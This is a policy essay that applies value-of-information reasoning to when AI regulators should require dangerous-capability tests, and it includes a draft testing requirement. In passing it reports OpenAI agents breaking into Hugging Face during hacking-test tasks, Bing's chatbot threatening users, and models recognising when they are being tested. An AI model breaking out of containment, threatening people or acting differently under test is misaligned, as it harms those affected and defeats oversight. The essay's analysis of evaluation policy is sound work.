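In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that none of the three ways they see to justify a probability gives a reliable forecast of human extinction from AI. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from theory. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from physics and the frequency of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technology and governance. The third is personal judgment, which varies enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among skilled forecasters. A high estimate from the experts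 was at least 100 times a low estimate from the forecasters.

When forecasters disagree about a risk, a good record on other questions doesn't show which of them to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1 percent. By one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster. They add that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, which a guess does not provide.

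*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable, because others can check who predicts AI progress well. This kind of check works for near-term forecasts but not for forecasts of extinction.

The objection is weaker for narrower questions. An uplift trial provides some evidence about whether a model helps novices, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, can be useful. But a regulator still has to guess how many people would misuse the model and how much damage they would do.

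A regulator who decides without estimating the probabilities and harms is still relying on a guess about them. In the running example, a regulator who allows wide release without a test is acting as if the expected harm were below $60m, the cost of restricting the model. Stating the estimate at least lets other people dispute it.

### How large the harm must be for the test to matter

A break-even analysis calculates how large an unknown quantity would have to be to change the decision. Regulators then need to judge only whether the true value is likely to be above or below that threshold.

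In its 2016 rule on airport body scanners, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, the US Transportation Security Administration could not say how many attacks the scanners would prevent, so it calculated how often they would have to prevent one to cover their cost. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the result was once every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. The calculation left out the indirect costs of an attack, so the scanners could be worthwhile even if they prevented attacks less often. It doesn't show that the scanners prevent any attacks, but it gives critics a specific figure to dispute.

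The table does the same for the broad test, varying the harm from releasing a dangerous model and keeping the other assumptions, including the 5 percent prior. Values are in millions of dollars.

| Harm from a dangerous release | Best choice without a test | Value of perfect information | Value of the broad test | Net benefit after $13m of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Release | 7 | 0 | −13.0 |
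| 1,000 | Release | 47 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| 2,000 | Restrict | 57 | 35.9 | 22.9 |
| 5,000 | Restrict | 57 | 20.9 | 7.9 |
| 10,000 | Restrict | 57 | 0 | −13.0 |
| 200,000 | Restrict | 57 | 0 | −13.0 |

The test is worth something only if the harm is between about $313m and $9.2bn. Outside that range, the result should not change the regulator's decision, which is to release the model if the harm is lower and restrict it if the harm is higher. The test is worth its $13m cost if the harm is between about $600m and $6.6bn, so two people whose estimates of the harm differ by a factor of ten could still agree to require it.

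The calculation can also show which disagreement matters. Suppose everyone accepts that a dangerous release would usually cost $500m but might cost $200bn. If the chance of the larger loss is 1 percent, the average harm is about $2.5bn and the regulator should require the test. At 5 percent, it is about $10.5bn and the test is worthless. The two sides should therefore argue about whether the chance is above or below roughly 4 percent, where the test loses all its value.

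### Why very high stakes favour safeguards

If the regulator would restrict the model even without a test, testing can save at most $57m, however large the potential harm. But the cost of wrongly clearing a dangerous model rises with that harm.

If the harm were $200bn, wide release after a clean result would have an expected loss of about $1.3bn, compared with $60m for restriction. A clean result could justify release only if the test caught more than about 99.5 percent of dangerous models. To be 95 percent confident of that, evaluators would have to test about 650 models known to be dangerous without missing one, and that is far more than anyone has.

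Regulators should now focus on whether the restrictions work. If the harm is $200bn, every 0.1 percentage point of probability that the restrictions fail completely adds $10m to the expected loss. A red-teaming exercise that led the developer to cut the chance of failure from 0.3 to 0.1 percent would be worth $20m, compared with $0.2m if the harm were $2bn. If the chance of failure stayed above about 0.44 percent, withholding the model for its whole useful year would be better, at a cost of $104m based on the $2m a week assumed earlier.

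### Deciding without an agreed probability

Suppose the harm is again $2,000m, but two advisers disagree about the prior probability that the model is dangerous. The optimist puts it at 0.5 percent and the pessimist at 20 percent. The table gives the expected cost of each policy in millions of dollars, including the $13m for testing. "Largest regret" is the most by which a policy's expected cost exceeds that of the best policy under the same adviser's prior.

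| Policy | Optimist's estimate | Pessimist's estimate | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a test | 10 | 400 | 205 | 340 |
| Restrict without a test | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Test, and restrict only if flagged | 26 | 73 | 50 | 16 |

The regulator should require the test if both advisers' opinions carry equal weight, since testing then has the lowest average cost. It also has the smallest regret. Neither adviser would choose to pay for the test, because no result would change either one's mind, but the optimist prefers it to restricting every model and the pessimist prefers it to releasing every model. They would have to agree in advance to follow the result, because afterwards one of them would always want to ignore it.

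A worst-case rule picks the policy whose highest estimated cost is lowest. Here it favours restricting the model without a test, which has a highest estimated cost of $60m, compared with $73m for testing. The choice depends entirely on the most pessimistic adviser's estimate. If that estimate were 14 percent instead of 20, this rule too would favour the test, so people would have a strong incentive to argue about whom the regulator consults.

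Suppose the regulator instead sets a fixed risk target, allowing wide release only if both advisers put the chance of danger below 1 percent. After a clean result from the broad test, the pessimist's estimate would still be 3 percent, so the regulator would have to restrict the model or require a test that catches at least 97 percent of dangerous models with the same rate of false alarms. A fixed target is easy to explain, but it ignores what people lose when a model is restricted, so a trivial chatbot would need the same evidence as a model that doctors rely on.

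Regulators could also look for policies that work under any estimate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor list "no regret" measures that they think would help whatever happens with AI, including early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. One reader of their earlier essay replied that uncertainty also means the risk could turn out to be high, so policies should work in that case too. In the example, no policy is best under both advisers' estimates. The regulator could adopt every measure on the list and still have to decide whether to require the test.

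Running the calculation under several rules takes little effort. If they all lead to the same requirement, the dispute about probabilities doesn't matter for that decision. Otherwise, the regulator should say which rule it followed and why.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

People who can't agree on probabilities often argue instead about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They have since suggested that governments could get evidence faster by encouraging testing before release, making companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. They also want developers and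 testers to publish the conditions of a test, such as who paid for it and how its results affected the release decision.

The best argument for their position is that a policy based on a mistaken fear can be costly and achieve nothing. They therefore ask for evidence of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. If half of the $2,000m harm in the running example would happen without the model, the model adds $1,000m of harm. The regulator should then release the model by default instead of restricting it, and the test's value comes from flags, which can change that decision, rather than from clean results.

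Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demands for evidence have often served to delay action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take "no action" on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of denial, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Bommasani and colleagues accept that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty in this way.

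Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and a disaster may have no precedent, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights. They note that the 2024 article did not disclose the business ties of five of its 17 authors. That is a fair criticism, though it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

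Casper and colleagues think the right response to poor evidence depends on the kind of rule. "Substantive" rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while "process" rules govern how they go about it, for example by making them register models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule now, since the rule will produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including risk assessments by developers and outsiders, and argue that these are much less burdensome than substantive rules.

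Despite their labels, both sides want governments to help produce evidence. They disagree mainly about what should happen in the meantime. A testing requirement is harder to classify than registration. It produces information, but the broad test costs $13m including delay, and a flag leads to a restriction.

Value-of-information reasoning supports part of each position. Suppose a regulator with a 5 percent prior restricted only models that were more likely than not to be dangerous. A flag from the broad test raises the chance of danger only to 19 percent, so the regulator would release every model. The expected loss would be $100m per model, compared with $24.1m if the regulator acted on flags. That standard of proof would make the test useless, much as Casper and colleagues fear. But if the optimist's prior of 0.5 percent were right, a flag would raise the chance of danger to only 2.2 percent,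 and acting on it would do more harm than good.

A lack of evidence is therefore not in itself a reason to release a model or to restrict it. The regulator should compare the expected losses using what it knows now, choose the better option for now, and gather more evidence if that could change the choice. With a 5 percent prior, the regulator should allow only a restricted release while the test runs, a decision it can reverse within weeks.

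### When a release cannot be undone

Some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, can't be reversed. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the usual cost-benefit comparison favours irreversible steps too much if people will learn more later. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming. If the owner waits to learn the forest's value, clearing it is then worth 140, while keeping it is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it has little value. An owner who waits can choose the better option in either case, but one who clears the forest immediately can't get it back.

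In the running example, suppose the chance of danger is 2 percent and the developer wants to publish the weights. The expected loss from publishing is $40m, less than the $60m from a year of restriction, so a simple comparison favours publishing. Now suppose six months of restricted release will show whether the model is dangerous. Waiting costs $30m, plus another $30m if the model is dangerous and has to stay restricted. The expected loss from waiting is therefore $30.6m, so being able to decide later is worth $9.4m. When the regulator can wait and learn, it should allow immediate publication only if the chance of danger is below about 1.5 percent, instead of 3 percent.

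If the developer ran the model on its own servers and could withdraw it, releasing it widely from the start would be better. Assuming that harm builds up evenly over the year, the developer could stop half of it, so the expected loss would be $20.6m. Waiting would also be a mistake if nobody would learn anything in the meantime. The OECD stresses that uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn must all be present.

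Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that this option value is distinct from the value of information but can't exceed it. In the example, learning the truth immediately would be worth $38.8m. Some of his conclusions change when the choice is not all or nothing, as with a gradual release. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, greater uncertainty makes delaying an irreversible commitment more valuable, but it can also make a small trial with limited losses more valuable. A regulator can use restricted release as that trial.

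Option value may be modest in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica where option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary values accurately. Delay can also have irreversible effects. In climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, but the warming that happens while governments wait is also hard to reverse.

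### Quotas and speed limits for new technology

The forest's owner learns and decides, but an AI developer usually knows more than the regulator and has less reason to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule with the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn. Their answer is a fixed fee and a hard quota on development:

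L* = the level l that maximises [U(μ₀, l) − U(μ₀, 0)] + V(μ₀, l)

λ* = U(μ₀, L*) − U(μ₀, 0)

Here μ₀ is the shared initial probability that the technology is beneficial. U and V are the developer's and society's expected payoffs from development up to level l. L* is the quota and λ* is the fee.

Below the quota, the developer pays nothing extra to continue, so it responds freely to bad news. The model assumes that the developer always wants at least as much development as society does, so if it chooses to stop, society would want it to stop too. The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which the developer is just hopeful enough to continue but a regulator with the same information would stop. This can happen when harm comes in rare disasters, because each month without one makes the technology look safer. Without a hard limit, society's possible loss can be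 unbounded.

If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the quota as its own beliefs change. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, extend the analysis to learning that comes simply with time. They recommend a cap that rises along the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. They prove that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer learns and however much more risk-tolerant it is than society. When there are finitely many levels of technology, it is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. A slower pace can also give people time to develop protections.

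AI regulators could set such a cap on how widely a developer makes its model available, and required tests would provide some of the evidence for raising the cap.

The proofs assume that development can't be reversed, that the developer knows at least as much as the regulator, and that the regulator can enforce the cap. They also start from an agreed probability that the technology is beneficial and agreed payoffs for society. The rules are therefore robust to what a developer hides, but the optimist and the pessimist would still set different caps. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide. In the June 2026 version of their paper, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they judged that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments now seemed premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

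## Choosing a set of tests and writing the requirement

A regulator usually has to choose several tests. It can't do this by valuing each one separately and requiring every test worth more than it costs.

### Why the values of tests don't add up

Suppose another laboratory offers a second test with the same sensitivity (0.9) and specificity (0.8) as the broad test. (All figures in the running example are assumptions.) Each test is worth $35.9m by itself, but the pair can't be worth the sum of $71.8m, because even perfect information is worth only $57m.

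The table shows the results for 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, if the two tests' errors are independent.

| Results | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of danger | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two flags | 40.5 | 38 | 52% | Restrict |
| One flag, one clean result | 9 | 304 | 2.9% | Release |
| Two clean results | 0.5 | 608 | 0.08% | Release |

Adding the twin to the broad test lowers the expected loss from $24.1m to $23.7m per model. This $0.4m reduction is far less than the twin's $5m price. When the tests disagree, the chance of danger is just under the 3 percent break-even point, so the regulator loses almost as much by releasing the model as by restricting it. If the twin always made the same mistakes as the broad test, adding it would not lower the expected loss at all.

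The regulator also has to decide how to combine the results. Restricting every model with at least one flag would raise the expected loss to $24.5m, more than with the broad test alone, because it would restrict another 304 safe models to stop 9 dangerous ones.

The twin's value depends on the prior probability of danger. At 10 percent, the regulator should restrict a model with mixed results, and the twin would add $8.8m. Judging tests one at a time can also mislead the regulator. At the original 5 percent, a third independent test would add $12.1m on top of the twin, because the regulator could then follow the majority. The two tests together would add $12.5m and cost $10m, but a regulator that had already rejected the twin would never consider the third test. The regulator should therefore compare whole sets of tests, though finding three with independent errors would be hard.

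A test can even be valuable as an addition to another test when it would be worth nothing by itself. In an earlier version of the example, only 70 percent of dangerous models would do harm by the route that the broad test examines, which cut the test's value to $15.5m. Suppose a second test covers the other route equally well. By itself, it would flag only 41 percent of dangerous models, too few for a clean result to justify wide release, so it would be worth nothing. It would be worth $13.2m when added to the broad test.

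For this reason, Gekker and colleagues recommend covering a range of conditions. A set of tests for finding software flaws, for example, should include different types of flaw and different programming languages. They also recommend some overlap between tests, because a capable model may fail a particular test, and a weak one pass it, for seemingly random reasons. The calculation assigns little value to overlap because it assumes that the regulator knows each test's accuracy. A regulator who suspects that one test is broken has more reason to pay for a second, similar test.

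### Comparing the kinds of evaluation

In the table, E marks an entry that rests on a published result or a documented case, and J marks a judgement.

| Kind of test | Decision it could change | What a flag shows | What a clean result shows | Cost | When to require it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether to test further (J) | Little, since leading models outscore experts (E) | Quite a lot, if the model did its best (J) | Low (J) | As a screening test, while some models still fail (J) |
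| Agent tasks | Whether to restrict access or add filters (E) | A lot, if the tasks use real software (E) | Less if the model lacked good tools or enough time (E) | Medium to high (J) | When a model is more capable than those already cleared (J) |
| Uplift trials | Whether a model needs stricter safeguards (E) | A lot in a large trial, less in a small one (E) | The same (J) | High, mainly because of delay (J) | After a flag from a cheaper test, if safeguards are still undecided (J) |
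| Red-teaming | Whether to repair or strengthen safeguards (E) | A lot, because the attack worked (E) | Depends on the attackers' skill and time (J) | Medium, but experts are scarce (J) | Whenever a release relies on safeguards (J) |
| Tests of behaviour | Whether to allow internal use or more autonomy (J) | Quite a lot, even if the model suspected a test (E) | Little, if the model recognises tests (J) | Medium (J) | Before internal use and before release (J) |

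Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which chose what to publish. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.58 on a virology exam where experts averaged 0.22. Small groups of experts can also disagree widely. When three chemists rated how much the model helped them plan a chemical attack, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero out of four.

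The costs are based on judgement because developers seldom publish them. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), from a US agency that advises on technology policy, cites a business group's estimate that an AI audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Another group told the agency that audits were cheap compared with developing the system. Neither estimate was specifically about tests for dangerous abilities.

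### A model requirement

The draft requirement below is for a dangerous-abilities test like the broad test. It assumes a law that gives the regulator power over release, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Draft text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and of any other model that the regulator designates because of its measured abilities | A developer's low revenue doesn't make its model safe |
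| Decision | The regulator will use the result to choose between wide and restricted release | Nobody can set a sensible pass mark without knowing the decision |
| Trigger | The developer runs a screening test before wide release and after each major update. A flag triggers the full test, unless the model is no more capable than one already cleared for the same kind of release | The full test is worth most when a cheap one has raised a doubt |
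| Who runs the full test | An evaluator that the regulator assigns and pays from a fund to which all covered developers contribute | An evaluator that the developer hires has a reason to please it |
| Report | The evaluator sends the regulator and the developer every run, with the model version, tools, time limit, scoring rule, active safeguards and any signs that the model recognised the test | The regulator can compare results, and nobody can report only the best run |
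| Clean result | The regulator allows wide release | In the running example, all of the test's value comes from this step |
| Flag | The model stays on restricted release. The developer may submit a changed version for one new test | The developer can't bargain over the result or keep trying until the model passes |
| No usable result | The result counts as a flag. If the test was faulty, the evaluator repeats it at no cost to the developer | Nobody gains from a broken test |
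| Deadline | The evaluator reports within 20 business days, during which restricted release may go ahead. If the report is late, the regulator decides within five days on the evidence it has | Restricted release lowers the cost of waiting, and the deadline limits it |
| Expiry | The requirement lapses after 12 months unless the regulator publishes evidence that the test still changes decisions | AI tests can go out of date within months |

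If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, restricted release has to continue until every stage of testing is complete.

Anthropic already uses a similar trigger for its own expensive tests. It says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier of capability, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes such a model, which is less capable than the company's best. But the public can use Anthropic's most capable models only with strict filters, so a weaker model could still be unsafe without them. The draft therefore compares a new model only with models already cleared for the same kind of release.

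The reporting line is detailed because small differences in procedure can change a result. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, point out that AI companies often run different tests, and that even when they run the same one they may use different versions, tools or settings. When Anthropic recently updated the software for its virology exam, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but with a pass mark of 0.57, the old and new versions would have flagged different models.

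A regulator can reduce the burden of reporting without shortening the list of required tests. For example, auditors could run specific queries on a developer's data without receiving all of it, as NTIA's report suggests.

### When a rule names a test but no consequence

If the law contained only the lines about coverage, the trigger and the report, the developer would pay for the test, and people would start arguing about what the result meant only after seeing it.

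*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes how this can go wrong. A company facing a tight deadline may dismiss a warning as a false positive and put its remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, perhaps by running new tests chosen to give a reassuring answer. In the running example, most flags really are false alarms, so the excuse will often sound plausible. But if developers got half of all flags dismissed, whether or not the models were dangerous, the expected loss would be $62.1m per model, which is more than if the regulator skipped testing and restricted every model.

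Test results can leave a lot of room for interpretation. For example, Anthropic recently tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safety training could run a covert influence campaign. The score was in the range the company associates with its higher level of concern about manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Those objections are reasonable, but they would also have applied before the test. If a law had required the test, the regulator should have decided beforehand either to act on a high score or to find a better test.

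OpenAI's safety framework, by contrast, requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches its "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that, after further evaluations, Astra was the first model to reach this level and therefore needed the stronger safeguards. OpenAI still judged for itself whether Astra had reached the level, so the draft has an outside evaluator run the test.

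### How often to repeat a test

Bova and colleagues model testing over time by placing dangerous abilities on a single scale and assuming that each test detects a particular level of danger. As AI improves, the true level rises. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high.

If the tests detect danger at a constant rate k along the scale, the chance that they have missed the crossing of a danger threshold is

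Chance of a missed crossing = e^(−k(y − y*))

Here y* is the threshold and y is the current true level. In one example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and the true level rises by one at each step. Strong tests detect the crossing after half a step on average, and tests a quarter as sensitive take about one and a half steps. These delays correspond to detection rates of about 2 and 0.5. One step after the crossing, there would be a 14 percent chance that the strong tests had missed it and a 61 percent chance that the weak ones had.

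The results are worse if evaluators have few tests for the higher levels. When Bova and colleagues cut the detection rate above level 6 to 0.1, the chance that the weak tests never detect the crossing rises from just under 10 percent to about 40 percent. But if evaluators put all their effort into the highest levels, they won't see the danger approaching. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level and harder ones, and warn that starting late makes catching up more expensive.

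In their model, an AI system that has passed a test will keep passing it, so only tests between the system's old ability level and its new one provide new information. This suggests that a regulator should repeat a test of dangerous abilities when a system improves or gains new tools, rather than once a year.

The model includes only one scale of danger and no false alarms, and its numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR but found it too difficult to infer detection rates from them. The model also measures delay but not the resulting losses, so a regulator has to supply those.

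A simple calculation for the running example does this. Suppose a model is already on wide release and each month there is a 1 percent chance that an update makes it dangerous. If this happens at a random time between two tests, the harm lasts for half the interval on average before a test reveals it. The average monthly cost, and the interval that minimises it, are

Monthly cost = K/T + hDT/2

Best interval T = √(2K/(hD))

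Here T is the number of months between tests, K is the cost of a test, h is the monthly chance of becoming dangerous, and D is the harm per month. With a $5m test and $2,000m of harm spread over a year, the best interval is about two and a half months. Screening first would cut the average cost of testing a safe model to about $2.2m, because only 40 percent of safe models would need the full test. The best interval would then be about seven weeks. If h doubled, the best interval would shrink by about 30 percent. The calculation assumes that the tests miss no dangerous models and that false alarms don't lead to restrictions.

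Safeguards need repeated testing even if the developer hasn't announced an update. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, which the biosecurity group now runs regularly on models from ten developers. Between early October and early November 2026, most scores hardly changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent. SecureBio had already found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. A regulator could run a cheap check like this every few weeks and bring in red-teamers if the results changed.

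### When to drop a test

A test is not worth requiring if nearly every covered model gets the same result and the exceptions are too rare to justify the cost. The threshold depends on what the regulator would do without the test. In the running example, the regulator restricts models by default, so only clean results are useful, and each saves at most $60m. A $5m test therefore can't be worth its price if fewer than one in 12 models gets a clean result.

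If the regulator would release models by default, only flags are useful, but each flag could save up to $1,940m, so the same test might be worth keeping even if it flagged only one model in 380. Regulators should therefore be quicker to drop a test that flags nearly every model than one that nearly every model passes.

Hacking tests have become too easy especially quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI agents built by the security firm Armadin beat every public hacking test within four weeks. The firm's co-founder said that by late 2025 his team considered the tests "useless". Armadin sells attacks by AI agents as a service, so it has an interest in this view, but Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about one well-known test.

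Cybench is a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, published in 2024. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89 percent of the challenges Anthropic used and Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them. Claude Mythos Preview then solved all 35 challenges in each of ten attempts. Anthropic wrote that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the most capable models and turned to tests on real software, including one in which models had to exploit flaws in the Firefox 147 browser.

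By September, the section on hacking ability in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 no longer included Cybench. It also lacked CyberGym, which Mougan and colleagues had suggested in February for higher-risk models. It included the Firefox test and ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. ExploitBench divides an attack into 16 milestones, so it can measure progress even when the attack fails. Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.8 milestones, which leaves some room for later models to do better.

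Harder replacement tests can be more dangerous to run. Another test in the September section, ExploitGym, is the set of tasks OpenAI was using when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator that replaces a test should therefore check again whether evaluators can contain the agents during the new one.

A regulator should also drop a test of dangerous abilities if the regulator will require the safeguards whatever the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help people make known biological weapons, and the company applied the same biological safeguards as for Claude Fable 5. Only tests of whether the model could help develop new biological weapons could still change its classification. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) similarly lists hacking tests for the Critical level but none for the lower High level. The money saved would often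 be better spent on red-teaming the safeguards.

Some tests should be dropped because they measure the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to stop using a test in which models design pieces of DNA to get past the checks at companies that make DNA to order. It doubts that a good score means the DNA would work, and the automatic grader may reject some valid designs and accept useless ones. The test is still difficult, since Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses.

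A regulator can drop a test for the leading models and keep requiring it for others. Knowledge questions that every large developer's model answers easily may still distinguish between smaller developers' models, and they cost little to run.

The regulator needs a replacement ready before it drops a test that still matters. El Filali and Bedar cite Ofir Press, who created a widely used programming test and advises that the best models should solve no more than 10 percent of a new test at first. He considers a test already obsolete if they start at 80 percent. A harder test stays useful for longer, but if every model fails it, the result can't change a decision today. The regulator should therefore pay for such tests in advance and require them only when some models begin to succeed.

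Developers' experimental tests are one source of replacements. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built it from 21 results that seven academics had not yet published, so a model can't just remember the answers. The company uses the test for exploration. A regulator could collect scores from developers who volunteer them, and make the test compulsory only once it knew which result would justify a restriction.
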